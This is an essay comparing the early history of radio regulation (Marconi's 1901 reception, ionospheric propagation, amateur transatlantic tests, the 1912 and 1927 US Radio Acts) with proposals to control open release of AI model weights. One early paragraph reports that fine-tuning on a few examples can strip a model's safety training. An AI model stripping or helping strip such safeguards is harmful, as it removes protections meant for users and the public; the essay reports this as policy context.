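# What the history of radio shows about controlling the open release of AI model weights

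## What does the comparison between radio and open weights claim?

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, and governments are deciding which models, if any, developers should be barred from publishing. One argument holds that states may be able to control the release of AI models because they managed to control radio. Between 1901 and the 1920s, radio carried farther and drew in more people than leading physicists and regulators had expected, yet states brought most transmitting under law.

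### Radio and model weights

A radio transmitter drives a rapidly alternating current through an antenna, which gives off electromagnetic waves. A receiver tuned to the same frequency picks them up and turns them back into dots and dashes, speech or music. Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz, and wavelength is the distance from one crest of the wave to the next. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second, so wavelength is that speed divided by frequency. A signal at 1.5 million hertz has a wavelength of 200 meters, and one at 3 million hertz has a wavelength of 100 meters. When two stations in the same area transmit on one frequency, a listener may hear both at once and be unable to understand either. Engineers call this interference, and it is one reason usable frequencies are scarce. Westling (2026), in *The Invisible Infrastructure*,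 adds that the law also makes them scarce, because legal rights determine who may transmit, where and on what conditions.

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real text, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over an enormous quantity of writing. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialized chips and weeks or months. Running a finished model to answer a question takes far less hardware and time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which people use to run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware.

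Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A clinic might use it to teach a model its own vocabulary. Others use it to remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The experiment fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's own service, so closed models have this weakness too. However, a company could stop such fine-tuning on its own service, whereas it loses that control once it publishes the weights.

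A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Users send questions over the internet and receive answers, and the developer can log the questions, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model overnight. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without further contact with the developer, who cannot recall the copies. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose developers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), a full description of the model's design and enough code to run it on any input. Many releases fall between closed and open-weight. A developer may publish the code for running a model but keep the weights private, or publish the weights under a restrictive license, as *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in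 open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, points out.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the comparison has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts and regulators did not foresee radio's reach.
2. States later brought radio under control.
3. The controls that worked did so for reasons that historians can identify.
4. Those reasons also hold for model weights.
5. Therefore similar controls on model weights should work.

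The failure of foresight matters less to the comparison than its place at the head of the list suggests. Whether a physicist in 1901 guessed radio's range correctly has no bearing on whether a license could keep a station off the air 25 years later. The failure of foresight does answer the objection that a technology that has outrun every forecast can't be governed. It also gives some reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, including the reassuring ones.

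States tried to control stations, equipment, listeners and foreign signals, with very different results. Even the best-known success, the US Radio Act of 1927, has a disputed history. The US Supreme Court later endorsed the account that the airwaves were in chaos until Congress acted. An essay from Clemson University calls this account false. It argues that first-come rights to frequencies, which the Commerce Department enforced under an older statute, kept order from 1920 on. If the essay is right, the 1927 Act may not deserve the credit it usually gets for bringing order to the airwaves.

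The step from radio to weights is the hardest part of the argument, and it depends heavily on how broadly one describes the reasons for wanting licensing. If the reason is that stations' neighbors could ruin their signals, the argument fails, because two people running the same model do not disturb each other. If the reason is that the people under the rule gained something from it, the argument might still apply to weights. ProMarket notes that regulation was a priority for established broadcasters and also for the makers of radio sets, who stood to lose if stations moved to wavelengths that their receivers could not pick up. An advocate of controls on weights would have to say who would play the set makers' role. If nobody would, radio gives no reason to expect controls on weights to succeed, though it does not show that they cannot.

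### Three surprises

The claim that nobody foresaw radio's reach bundles together how far signals carried, who took up the technology and what they used it for.

Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian inventor, meant to send radio signals across the Atlantic, although the common version of the story treats the crossing as an accident. He had a powerful station built in Cornwall for the purpose before he reported hearing its signal in Newfoundland in December 1901. Physicists were surprised because they had expected the waves to travel in straight lines and miss the far side of a curved Earth. *Taking Tech to Task*, in The Hedgehog Review, recounts that the US Radio Act of 1912 confined amateurs to short waves. Regulators were surprised in turn when amateurs used those waves to cross the Atlantic in the early 1920s.

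The amateurs themselves were a surprise. In 1921 Herbert Hoover, the future president, took charge of American radio as secretary of commerce. In *Radio Gets A Policeman*, a memoir that American Heritage republished in 2025, he recalls that his son had "gone daft on wireless" and cluttered the house with home-built apparatus. By 1922 Hoover said he was astonished by how fast broadcasting had spread, according to the National Archives' *When New Communications Media Reach Maturity* (2020), and he had a small receiver installed at home to understand the complaints citizens were sending his department.

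Those complaints were about broadcasting, which radio's builders had not planned for. Marconi's customers, mostly shipping lines and navies, wanted a wireless telegraph with one sender and one recipient. Broadcasting sends the same program to anyone who owns a receiver. Hoover gave a speech in Pittsburgh in January 1921 that he thought was probably one of the earliest to be broadcast.

These are worth keeping apart because each makes a different kind of rule fail. National borders are a poor basis for control if signals cross oceans. A rule aimed at a handful of companies fails once schoolboys start transmitting, and a law written for ships' telegraphs hardly applies to a station that plays dance music to a city. With weights, too, a forecaster may correctly judge how well a model will run on cheap hardware and still be wrong about who downloads it or what they do with it.

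### What counts as a control that works

A control on a technology works if it changes what people do, if the change lasts as long as intended, and if the drawbacks are acceptable. It does not have to stop everyone. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, describes a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. But the FCC oversees more than three million licenses, and a few pirates do not show that licensing has failed to change behavior. Licensing has also certainly lasted. Wheeler's complaint is about its drawbacks. He argues that licenses came to protect the businesses that held them from competitors more than they protected the public.

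American export controls on encryption did worse. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, traces them from the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography and strong encryption became useful outside the military. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding of such research, then warned that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules. In 1979 it began talking publicly with universities, and researchers then agreed to a limited security review. That agreement weakened over the next two decades as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption, which the government still treated as a munition. The controls began to fall after the National Academies published a report criticizing them in 1996, and most were gone within a few years.

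Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, probably the ones the security agencies most feared, got it anyway. The controls did not last, and they did considerable harm. There is some evidence that US software firms lost sales to foreign rivals. Deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption also entered technical standards and left security holes. Researchers found some as late as 2023, in a radio system that emergency services use.

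Vermeer's example of success is the pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material that combines segments from different organisms. Scientists themselves proposed the pause in the 1970s, and academic and industrial laboratories observed it. The pause was short, as intended, and ended after about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume.

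### Historical comparisons in AI policy

Vermeer compares four technologies on characteristics relevant to governance to explain why such cases turned out differently. The entries for genetic engineering describe it as it was at the time of Asilomar.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use (civilian and military) | High barriers to entry | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
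| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer suggests that parts of the nuclear regime may suit AI if it poses grave risks, takes great resources to acquire and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If the risks are minimal, governments can leave most of the work to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous and cheap to develop, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, where researchers built a consensus on the rules, and warns against repeating what happened with encryption. He says policymakers should be wary of any mechanism that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

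Radio is not among his four cases, but it can be described by the same characteristics. Early radio carried safety risks, since idle chatter could drown out a ship's distress call. Navies and hobbyists both used it, and hobbyists could afford it. It also depended on transmitters and antennas that an inspector could find and seize. None of the four technologies has that combination, though nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering each differ from radio on only one characteristic. Encryption differs in having no physical asset, so comparing it with radio helps in judging how much a physical asset matters.

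Researchers still often compare AI to nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that do so and defends the practice against critics who think bombs and software are too different. Hatz argues that a precedent can supply concepts, show what will fail or make ambitious proposals respectable even if it doesn't closely resemble AI. But the comparison doesn't fully cover open release, because the spread of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, as Sastry and colleagues (2024, cited in Hatz) observe.

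Hatz also passes on two warnings about method: history does not show what would have happened otherwise, and a single technology is a sample of one. The second problem is slightly smaller for radio because many countries tried several kinds of control, but they copied one another and negotiated common rules, so these were hardly independent trials. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, takes a similar approach to American steamboats, which Congress regulated in 1838, 1852 and 1871.

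Very little published work compares early radio with open weights. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI, including fire, electricity and nuclear weapons, but not radio. It does discuss comparisons used to argue against limits on release, including those with open science and computer security. In computer security, publishing a software flaw has usually helped defenders, who can then repair it. The review expresses doubt that this carries over to AI, since the weaknesses that AI exploits may lie in society, where repairs are far slower and more expensive.

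Writers who cite radio law mostly argue about whether AI should have a regulator. Topper, in *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*, wants a body modeled on the one Congress created for radio in 1927, while an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) cites the law that created it to argue against regulating AI. In a column that the Milwaukee Independent reposted, former US labor secretary Robert Reich presents Hoover as a model and proposes, among other measures, incentives for open-source AI.

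Wheeler comes closest to the question of weights. His Brookings essay argues against a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale. Wheeler replies that freely available models are not scarce in the way the airwaves are, and that licensing the largest developers would leave many "pirate AI" models outside the system. His case is, if anything, stronger than he makes it, because the FCC finds pirate stations by tracing their signals with direction-finding vehicles, and a model running on a private computer broadcasts no signal for them to trace. He does want AI to have technical standards, aimed at effects, like those the FCC sets for any device that emits a radio signal, including the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. But licensing and technical standards both come from the mature system that he ran, and he says almost nothing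 about the decades when governments were still finding out which controls would work.

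## Why did radio reach farther than experts and regulators expected?

Experts underestimated radio's range twice. Around 1900 many physicists compared radio waves to light and thought the curve of the Earth would block any signal across the Atlantic. By 1920 transatlantic radio was an established business, but it used waves thousands of meters long, and engineers thought waves of 200 meters or less were nearly useless beyond a few hundred miles. That belief came from careful measurements that people applied too widely.

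### The signal from Poldhu

Radio waves are the same kind of wave as light, only much longer, and light does not visibly bend around a hill. All waves spread a little into the shadow behind an obstacle, an effect called diffraction, but the effect is weak when the obstacle is much larger than the wavelength. Marconi later estimated that his station at Poldhu, in Cornwall, transmitted at a wavelength of about 366 meters, and the Earth's circumference is about 110,000 times that.

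MT Shortwave (2012) used Google Earth to put the distance from Poldhu to St. John's, Newfoundland, at 2,140 miles, or about 3,440 kilometers. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometers) and d is the distance along the surface, then halfway across, the sea rises above a straight line between the two ends by

h = R × (1 − cos(d / 2R))

Here d / 2R is 0.27 radians, or about 15.5 degrees, and h is about 230 kilometers. *Scientists' reactions to Marconi's transatlantic radio experiment* (Ratcliffe, 1974) gives the "wall of ocean" a height of 160 kilometers. The formula gives that height for a path of about 2,860 kilometers, so Ratcliffe may have used the rounder figure of 1,800 miles, which also appears in *Marconi's Atlantic Leap* (Bussey, 2000), a history that the Marconi company published.

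Marconi had some grounds for confidence. In September 1899 his signals passed between Wimereux, on the French coast, and Chelmsford in Essex, although the curve of the sea rose 1,000 feet above the straight line between them. According to Bussey, tests like this one convinced him that he needed only a powerful enough transmitter. His belief grew stronger in the summer of 1901, when he received signals from Poldhu at Crookhaven in Ireland, 225 miles away. But the Earth's bulge is about 2.6 kilometers high on the Crookhaven path and some 90 times higher on the Atlantic path. Marconi was extrapolating as boldly as his critics, and he had no better theory of how the waves would get over the bulge.

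Marconi had planned to receive the signal from Poldhu at Cape Cod. In September 1901 a gale wrecked the ring of 20 masts at Poldhu, so he put up a simpler antenna there and decided to listen from Newfoundland, which was closer. Just before he sailed in November, he learned that the twin ring at Cape Cod had come down too. Poldhu sent the letter S, three dots in Morse code, for three hours each afternoon. On December 12 a kite held up 500 feet of wire over Signal Hill, and Marconi and his assistant George Kemp listened through a telephone earpiece. They reported hearing the three dots at 12:30, 1:10 and 2:20. The signal was too weak to print on paper tape, according to the Museum of the History of Science's *Atlantic crossing*, so the only record was what the two men wrote down.

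They soon had to stop because the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, which ran cables across the ocean, held a monopoly on telegraphy in Newfoundland until 1904. The grant covered telegraphy by any means, not just by wire, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador. Within days the company's lawyers threatened to sue. Neighboring Canada, where no such monopoly existed, offered Marconi a free site in Nova Scotia and $80,000 toward a station. The monopoly kept transatlantic radio out of Newfoundland for a while, but the work continued in Canada.

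### What did Marconi hear?

Newspapers at the time suggested that the dots were stray atmospheric electricity, and specialists still disagree about whether they were. Both listeners knew which signal to expect, and neither was independent. Belrose (1995), a Canadian radio scientist, adds that Poldhu's transmitter sparked so slowly that each dot would have sounded like a single click, similar to static.

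Belrose's main objection is the time of day. He calculates that the Poldhu antenna radiated at about 850,000 hertz, a wavelength of roughly 350 meters. The upper atmosphere absorbs such waves heavily in daylight, and at midday in Newfoundland the whole path was in daylight. Marconi's receiver had no amplifier, and he had given up on tuning it because the kite kept moving. In *A radioscientist's reaction to Marconi's first transatlantic wireless experiment* (2001), Belrose repeated that he found it difficult to believe the two men could have heard Poldhu.

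Marconi's next test was much better documented. In February 1902 he sailed west on the liner Philadelphia with a tuned receiver and an antenna on the ship's masts. With the captain as witness, he printed messages from Poldhu at up to 700 miles by day and 1,551 miles by night, and picked up the letter S at 2,099 miles. This showed that radio could reach across most of an ocean at night. But it made the midday reception in Newfoundland harder to explain, because the ship had received no readable messages beyond 700 miles in daylight. Ratcliffe found that every possible explanation required a receiver on Signal Hill much more sensitive than the ship's. Bussey considers the two results consistent, because the kite wire was longer than the ship's antenna and nearly vertical.

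A spark produces a broad spread of frequencies, and MacKeand and Cross (1995) argue in *Wide-band high frequency signals from Poldhu* that a substantial part of Poldhu's energy went out above 2 million hertz, on waves shorter than 150 meters, which can cross the ocean by day. They estimate that 50 trillionths of a watt reached the receiver, against typical noise 4,000 times stronger. They then allow a factor of 100 because a spark's power comes in brief peaks, and a factor of 10 because the ear is good at picking a pattern out of noise. These allowances raise the signal to a quarter of the noise under typical conditions, and equal to it on the quietest tenth of occasions. So even on their figures, Marconi would have needed some luck to hear the signal. Belrose's model also implies that the antenna could hardly have radiated those short waves. Nobody measured the transmitter's frequencies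 in 1901, and the parts that would settle the matter are lost.

If MacKeand and Cross are right, the first signal to cross the Atlantic traveled on short waves, and Marconi then spent most of two decades moving away from them. The physicists were wrong either way, because by December 1902 Marconi's new station in Nova Scotia had sent a complete message across the Atlantic to Poldhu.

### How the waves got around the Earth

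Between 1901 and 1918 some of Europe's best mathematicians, including Henri Poincaré and Arnold Sommerfeld, tried to show that diffraction could bend the waves enough after all. Meyer (2021), in *A note on radio wave propagation*, gives the general form of their results. With everything else fixed, the current in the receiving antenna should vary as

(1/λ) × e^(−c × d / λ^(1/3))

where λ (lambda) is the wavelength, d the distance and c a constant that differed from one theory to another. The exponential term makes the signal die away with distance, and more slowly for longer waves.

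In 1902 Arthur Kennelly in the United States and Oliver Heaviside in Britain independently proposed that a layer of electrically conducting air high in the atmosphere turned radio waves back toward the ground. Most academic papers ignored the idea until 1918. Radio engineers were more receptive, especially after the British physicist William Eccles took it up in 1912. *The transmission of electric waves over the surface of the Earth*, a Royal Society paper of 1915, treats the atmospheric theory as a fallback that arose from the "alleged failure" of the other explanations.

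Louis Austin, who ran long-distance measurements for the US Navy, showed that diffraction theory underestimated the strength of distant radio signals. In early 1913 the cruiser Salem sailed to Gibraltar while listening to the Navy's station at Arlington, Virginia, on a wavelength of 3,800 meters. At 3,700 kilometers, the theory predicted a received current of about 1 millionth of an ampere. Austin's *Quantitative Experiments in Radiotelegraphic Transmission* reports that the Salem measured about 5 millionths. Defenders of diffraction could still blame their own approximations until 1918, when the English mathematician G. N. Watson solved the problem rigorously and got the same rapid decay. A year later he added a reflecting layer to his equations, and the result agreed well with the Navy's data.

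Direct evidence for the layer came in the mid-1920s, when researchers began deliberately bouncing radio waves off it, as Yeang describes in his history. In December 1924, Edward Appleton and Miles Barnett had the BBC's Bournemouth transmitter slowly change its wavelength while they listened in Oxford. One wave reached them along the ground and another reflected from the layer. As the wavelength changed, the two waves moved in and out of step, so the signal rose and fell. If the sky path is longer than the ground path by a distance D, changing the wavelength from λ₁ to λ₂ produces D × (1/λ₁ − 1/λ₂) of these cycles. For example, if D is 90 kilometers, going from 385 to 395 meters produces about six. Appleton and Barnett could therefore count the cycles to find D, then use geometry to calculate the layer's height, which was roughly 100 kilometers.

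Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve used a more direct method near Washington in 1925. They had a transmitter send very short pulses and recorded each one twice a few miles away, first when it arrived along the ground and then when its echo arrived from above. If the echo arrived a thousandth of a second later, it had traveled an extra 300 kilometers, up and down, so the reflecting region was about 150 kilometers high.

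That region is now called the ionosphere. Sunlight knocks electrons off air molecules there, and a passing radio wave shakes the loose electrons, which bend the wave back toward the Earth. In the lowest part, where the air is denser, the shaken electrons keep hitting molecules and turn the wave's energy into heat. This loss is severe in daylight and mostly disappears at night, when the lowest part fades away. The loss also depends on wavelength. Very long waves turn back at the bottom edge and lose little energy. Waves of a few hundred meters penetrate farther and lose much of their energy by day. Still shorter waves shake the electrons less on each cycle, so they get through with less loss and bend back from higher up. Daytime range therefore falls and then rises again as the wavelength gets shorter. Before 1920, commercial and naval engineers had explored mainly the wavelengths over which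 it falls.

### The case against short waves

Marconi kept building bigger antennas to gain range, and bigger antennas naturally work at longer wavelengths. By Belrose's figures, his wavelengths grew from about 350 meters in 1901 to 1,100 in October 1902 and nearly 6,700 by late 1907. Others found that longer waves did carry better. In 1907 Reginald Fessenden, a Canadian-born inventor, transmitted from Massachusetts to the West Indies, 2,735 kilometers away, and found that the atmosphere absorbed waves of 1,500 meters far more than waves of 3,750 meters.

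Austin and his colleague Louis Cohen turned this pattern into a rule. From Navy tests in 1909 and 1910 they derived what engineers came to call the Austin-Cohen formula:

Iᵣ = 4.25 × (Iₜ × hₜ × hᵣ) / (d × λ) × e^(−0.0015 × d / √λ)

Iₜ and Iᵣ are the currents in the transmitting and receiving antennas, in amperes, and hₜ and hᵣ are the antennas' heights. All lengths, including the wavelength, are in kilometers. The fraction describes how the signal weakens as it spreads out, and the exponential term describes the additional loss along the path. The table applies the formula to a 5,000-kilometer path, with the same antennas and transmitting current for both wavelengths.

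| | 200 meters | 4,000 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Distance over which the exponential term falls to 37% | 298 km | 1,333 km |
| Exponent at 5,000 km | −16.8 | −3.75 |
| Exponential term at 5,000 km | 0.00000005 | 0.024 |
| Received current, relative to 200 meters | 1 | about 22,600 |

The exponential term alone is about 450,000 times smaller at 200 meters. The fraction is 20 times larger, because an antenna of a given height is more effective at a shorter wavelength. The received current is therefore about 22,600 times weaker. Received power is proportional to the square of the current, so the shorter wave delivers about 500 million times less power, a loss that no practical increase in transmitter power could offset.

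Austin said his formula applied to daytime transmission over salt water, and he vouched for it up to about 3,700 kilometers. His published measurements used waves of roughly 750 to 4,100 meters. He left out night signals, which he described in *Energy in Radiotelegraphy* (Austin, 1913) as stronger but "freakish and irregular." Leaving them out was sensible, since the navy wanted to know how far its signals would reliably reach.

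These limits mattered less to station planners. The Radio Club of America's *Story of the First Trans Atlantic Short Wave Message* (1950) describes the range curve engineers relied on around 1920. According to the curve, waves of 15,000 to 20,000 meters worked best for distances of 2,000 to 3,000 miles, and 200-meter waves reached at most 600 miles over water. Governments and companies had so little use for the short waves that they left them to amateurs, whom US law confined to 200 meters and below.

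### The amateurs cross the Atlantic

By 1920 amateurs were regularly reaching stations a thousand miles away, well beyond the curve. Their national association, the American Radio Relay League, tried to get signals to Britain in February 1921 and failed. Its magazine, QST (1922), attributed the failure to the short time allotted to each station and the fact that most of them used spark transmitters. Spark transmitters send bursts that die away quickly. The vacuum-tube transmitters that amateurs were starting to build send a continuous wave, which concentrates the power on one frequency and is easier to pick out.

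For the second attempt, in December 1921, the League sent one of its best operators, Paul Godley, to listen in Britain alongside local amateurs. It also designed the tests to keep listeners from imagining the signals they hoped to hear. Twenty-seven stations qualified for individual time slots by proving that they had covered 1,000 miles over land. Each got a secret five-letter code to transmit, and in Britain only the organizer, Philip Coursey, knew which code belonged to which station. Marconi and Kemp, by contrast, had listened for three dots that they had ordered themselves. The rest of each night's schedule was open to any American or Canadian amateur. The tests ran between midnight and 6 a.m. British time, when the path across the Atlantic was dark.

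Godley heard nothing useful in five nights near London. He moved to Ardrossan, on the Scottish coast, where he worked in a tent with a long wire strung low toward the sea. An inspector from a Marconi company sat with him and confirmed every signal. The first American amateur station they identified used the call sign 1AAW. The League traced that call sign to an amateur in Roxbury, Massachusetts, who had not touched a transmitter in six months. Someone else had been using it illegally, and nobody had found out who by the time of QST's report.

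Godley logged 26 stations. Eight British amateurs picked up about eleven stations, all using continuous waves, including some that Godley had missed. Most of the qualifying stations transmitted on 200 to 230 meters, although ten had permission to use longer waves, up to about 375 meters. Some of the stations whose signals crossed the Atlantic put 50 watts or less into their antennas, about as much power as a dim incandescent bulb uses.

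The best signal came from 1BCG, a station that six members of the Radio Club of America built in about three weeks in a field in Greenwich, Connecticut. It drew 990 watts and transmitted on 230 meters. At 2:52 a.m. on December 12, 1921, twenty years to the day after the reception on Signal Hill, Godley began copying a twelve-word message from it. He received the whole message on the first sending. In his log, reprinted in RSGB's *Transatlantic Tests 2*, he described the signal as strong and steady. Greenwich is more than 3,000 miles from Ardrossan, about five times the range that the engineers' curve allowed. The station cost little more than a thousand dollars. The Radio Club's account comes from the station's builders and is immodest, but Godley's log and other listeners' reports support its main claims.

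The crossing was unreliable. Godley heard no more American amateurs after that morning, although the tests ran for several more nights. It was also one-way, and no two amateurs conversed across the ocean until they moved to shorter waves. In November 1923 Léon Deloy, in Nice, and Fred Schnell, in West Hartford, Connecticut, exchanged messages for almost two hours. QST's report, quoted in RSGB's *Transatlantic Tests 4*, dates this to November 17. Electronics Notes' *First Atlantic Amateur Radio Contacts* gives November 27, on a specially authorized wavelength of 110 meters. Soon afterward, the first British amateur to make two-way contact with America did so from a small house in south London with a short garden.

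In October 1924 two London amateurs reached New Zealand with 100 watts on wavelengths of 80 to 100 meters, according to the Auckland Star's *Wonderful Wireless* (1924). Over that distance, about 18,000 kilometers, the exponential term in the Austin-Cohen formula would have cut the received current by a factor of about 10³⁷ at a wavelength of 100 meters.

### Long-wave stations and cables

Big companies and governments had invested in long-wave radio. Edwin Armstrong, one of the builders of 1BCG, recalls in the Radio Club of America's account that overseas stations after the First World War often needed several towers nearly a thousand feet high. The stations reached about 4,000 miles and sent perhaps 50 words a minute in good conditions. Some used huge alternators to generate the waves. The British Post Office opened a long-wave station at Rugby as late as January 1926.

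In October of that year it opened a short-wave service to Canada, built by the Marconi company. Armstrong writes that this circuit far outperformed every earlier method of long-distance communication, "radio or wire," and made it apparent that short waves would replace long ones. Short-wave stations used much lower masts and sent hundreds of words a minute. The amateurs' share of the credit is debatable, though they had at least shown publicly that low power was enough. Belrose writes that their success drew Marconi back to short waves in the early 1920s, but Marconi's engineer Charles Franklin had been experimenting with short-wave beams since 1916.

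The cable companies had worried about radio from the start, and their share prices slipped in London in the spring of 1902. Long-wave radio took some business from the cables without endangering them. The serious threat came about 25 years later from short-wave services, which Britain extended to Australia, South Africa and India in 1927. They charged less than the cables and quickly took much of their traffic. Governments did not want to lose the cables, which are harder to intercept than radio, and in 1928 a conference of the British Empire recommended a merger. In 1929 the British cable companies and Marconi's overseas telegraph business came under a single company, later named Cable & Wireless. By February 1930 Marconi engineers were publishing methods for planning new short-wave routes, including those in *World Wide Communications with Short Wireless Waves* (Eckersley and Tremellen,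 1930), which followed a year of monitoring signals.

### A rule outside its range

Both surprises came from applying a rule outside the conditions where it was known to work. Light travels in nearly straight lines but passes through the ionosphere, so experience with light gave no reason to expect that the sky could reflect radio. The Austin-Cohen formula described long waves by day very well, but the amateurs whose signals crossed the Atlantic used much shorter waves, at night, over a longer path.

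The formula's success made the second mistake harder to notice. By 1919 Watson had a theory that included a reflecting layer and reproduced the Navy's measurements, but both the theory and the measurements were about long waves. When short waves became important, Meyer notes, Watson's model could not explain how they behaved, and newer work soon absorbed it.

Experts had seen hints that radio could reach farther. Marconi's range on the Philadelphia had more than doubled after dark, and Austin knew that night signals were stronger. But these signals were too irregular for a reliable service, so the people with the best instruments set them aside. The belief in long waves also reinforced itself. Companies built long-wave stations because long waves had the better record, and those stations then produced more data about long waves. Vacuum tubes, which Austin did not have in 1910, also contributed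 a good deal to the 1921 crossings.

A careful reader of Austin's papers in 1920 could have seen that he had never tested 200-meter waves at night over the distance to Scotland, and that his confident figure of 600 miles therefore had little evidence behind it. The reader still could not have predicted that the waves would reach Scotland. Six amateurs took three weeks to find that out, while the radio companies were spending millions on long-wave equipment. It is also worth asking under what conditions anyone has tested a forecast about what people will be able to do with a published AI model.

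## Why did the first licensing laws fail, and why did their successor hold?

Legislators shared the engineers' low expectations and wrote the first radio laws for stations that exchanged telegrams, mostly with ships. The main American law, the Radio Act of 1912, broke down in 1926, when a judge and then the acting attorney general found that it gave the government almost no control over broadcasters. Congress replaced it with the Radio Act of 1927, whose essentials still govern American broadcasting.

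### Rules written for ships

The first international conference on radio met in Berlin in 1903, largely because Marconi's operators refused to exchange messages with ships that carried a competitor's equipment. A second Berlin conference, in 1906, produced the first radio treaty. It required coast stations to accept messages from ships regardless of the ships' equipment, and set two wavelengths, 300 and 600 meters, for this traffic. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, traces today's Radio Regulations, now more than 1,000 pages long, to the treaty's annex. The delegates were worried about operators refusing each other's messages, and they did not plan for a time when too many stations would transmit at once.

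Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 banned the use of radio equipment without a license from the Postmaster General, who also ran the state telegraph monopoly. People who wanted only to experiment had a right to a license. The Postmaster General could refuse anyone else a license or set its length and conditions.

The United States sent delegates to Berlin in 1903 but did not ratify a radio treaty until 1912, as the historian Richard John notes in *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed*. Ratification obliged Congress to pass a general radio law, and the sinking of the Titanic that April gave it another reason to do so. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, amateurs on the East Coast filled the air with noise and delayed the relay of the ship's distress call. The Radio Act of August 1912 gave distress calls absolute priority and required a license from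 the secretary of commerce for any station whose signals crossed a state line. It divided the wavelengths roughly as follows.

| Wavelength | Frequency | Main users under the 1912 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,600 meters | Below 187.5 kHz | Commercial stations |
| 600 to 1,600 meters | 187.5 to 500 kHz | Government |
| 200 to 600 meters | 500 to 1,500 kHz | Ships and commercial stations |
| 200 meters and below | 1,500 kHz and above | Amateurs |

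The Act's fifteenth regulation covered amateurs. Without special permission, a private station that neither did commercial business nor helped to develop equipment for sale could not use a wavelength above 200 meters or feed its transmitter more than one kilowatt. The power limit turned out to be generous, since the amateur station 1BCG reached Scotland without exceeding it.

The wavelength limit proved even more generous. By 1928, when short waves were known to travel long distances, American regulators were considering uses for frequencies up to 23,000 kilohertz. The range from 1,500 to 23,000 kilohertz is about 14 times as wide as everything below it. Congress had meant to put amateurs where they could do no harm, and it had put them in most of the spectrum that would later carry long-distance radio. But it had not given them an exclusive right to those frequencies, so nothing in the fifteenth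 regulation kept companies out when they wanted short waves.

### How the 1912 Act came apart

The Act caused little trouble until broadcasting began. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that interference was rare before the First World War because there were more than enough frequencies for everyone. *Regulation before Regulation* (Kirkpatrick, 2011) summarizes the standard account, in which the Act's drafters foresaw neither the number of new users nor what they would use radio for. The Commerce Department issued five broadcasting licenses in November 1921 and another 453 by the following July.

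Congress had reserved no frequencies for broadcasters. Hoover, as secretary of commerce, chose two, 750 and 833 kilohertz, and assigned every station in the country to one or the other. He knew his legal position was weak. The Radio Service Bulletin (1922) reports that a conference on radio telephony that spring asked Congress to give the secretary adequate authority. Congress did so five years later.

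Hoover first lost in court to a telegraph company, Intercity Radio, which had sent messages between New York and other cities since 1920. When its license expired in November 1921, Hoover refused to grant another because he could find no wavelength that Intercity could use without interfering with government and private stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), Justice Van Orsdel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Hoover had to grant one anyway. The secretary could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference, but he could not refuse a license to a qualified applicant.

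The department should have expected this. Van Orsdel quoted an opinion from October 1912, two months after the Act passed, in which the attorney general had told the secretary the same thing. He also quoted the House committee that recommended the bill, which had described licensing as a way to enumerate the country's stations, much like the system for documenting some 25,000 merchant ships. Congress had created a register of stations, and Hoover was trying to use it to control who could broadcast.

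Hoover could still choose wavelengths, and for three years that was nearly enough. After conferences in 1923 and 1924, his department opened the range from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz to broadcasting. Spacing channels 10 kilohertz apart made room for 96, and the department assigned each station to one. By November 1925 there were almost 600 stations, every channel had at least one, and another 175 applicants were waiting. Hoover told that month's radio conference that freedom of the air could not mean a broadcasting license for everyone who wanted one, according to *Take the Air*, a newspaper item of the time. The conference opposed widening the band or further cutting stations' hours and power, and it asked Congress for a new law.

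A month later, in December 1925, the radio manufacturer Zenith defied the limits of its license. The license allowed it to broadcast from Mount Prospect, Illinois, only from 10 p.m. to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's station in Denver did not want the time. Zenith went on the air at other times and on a different wavelength, 329.5 meters, one of six that American officials had informally agreed to leave to Canada. The government prosecuted Zenith for operating outside its license, a crime that carried a fine of up to $500 and forfeiture of the equipment.

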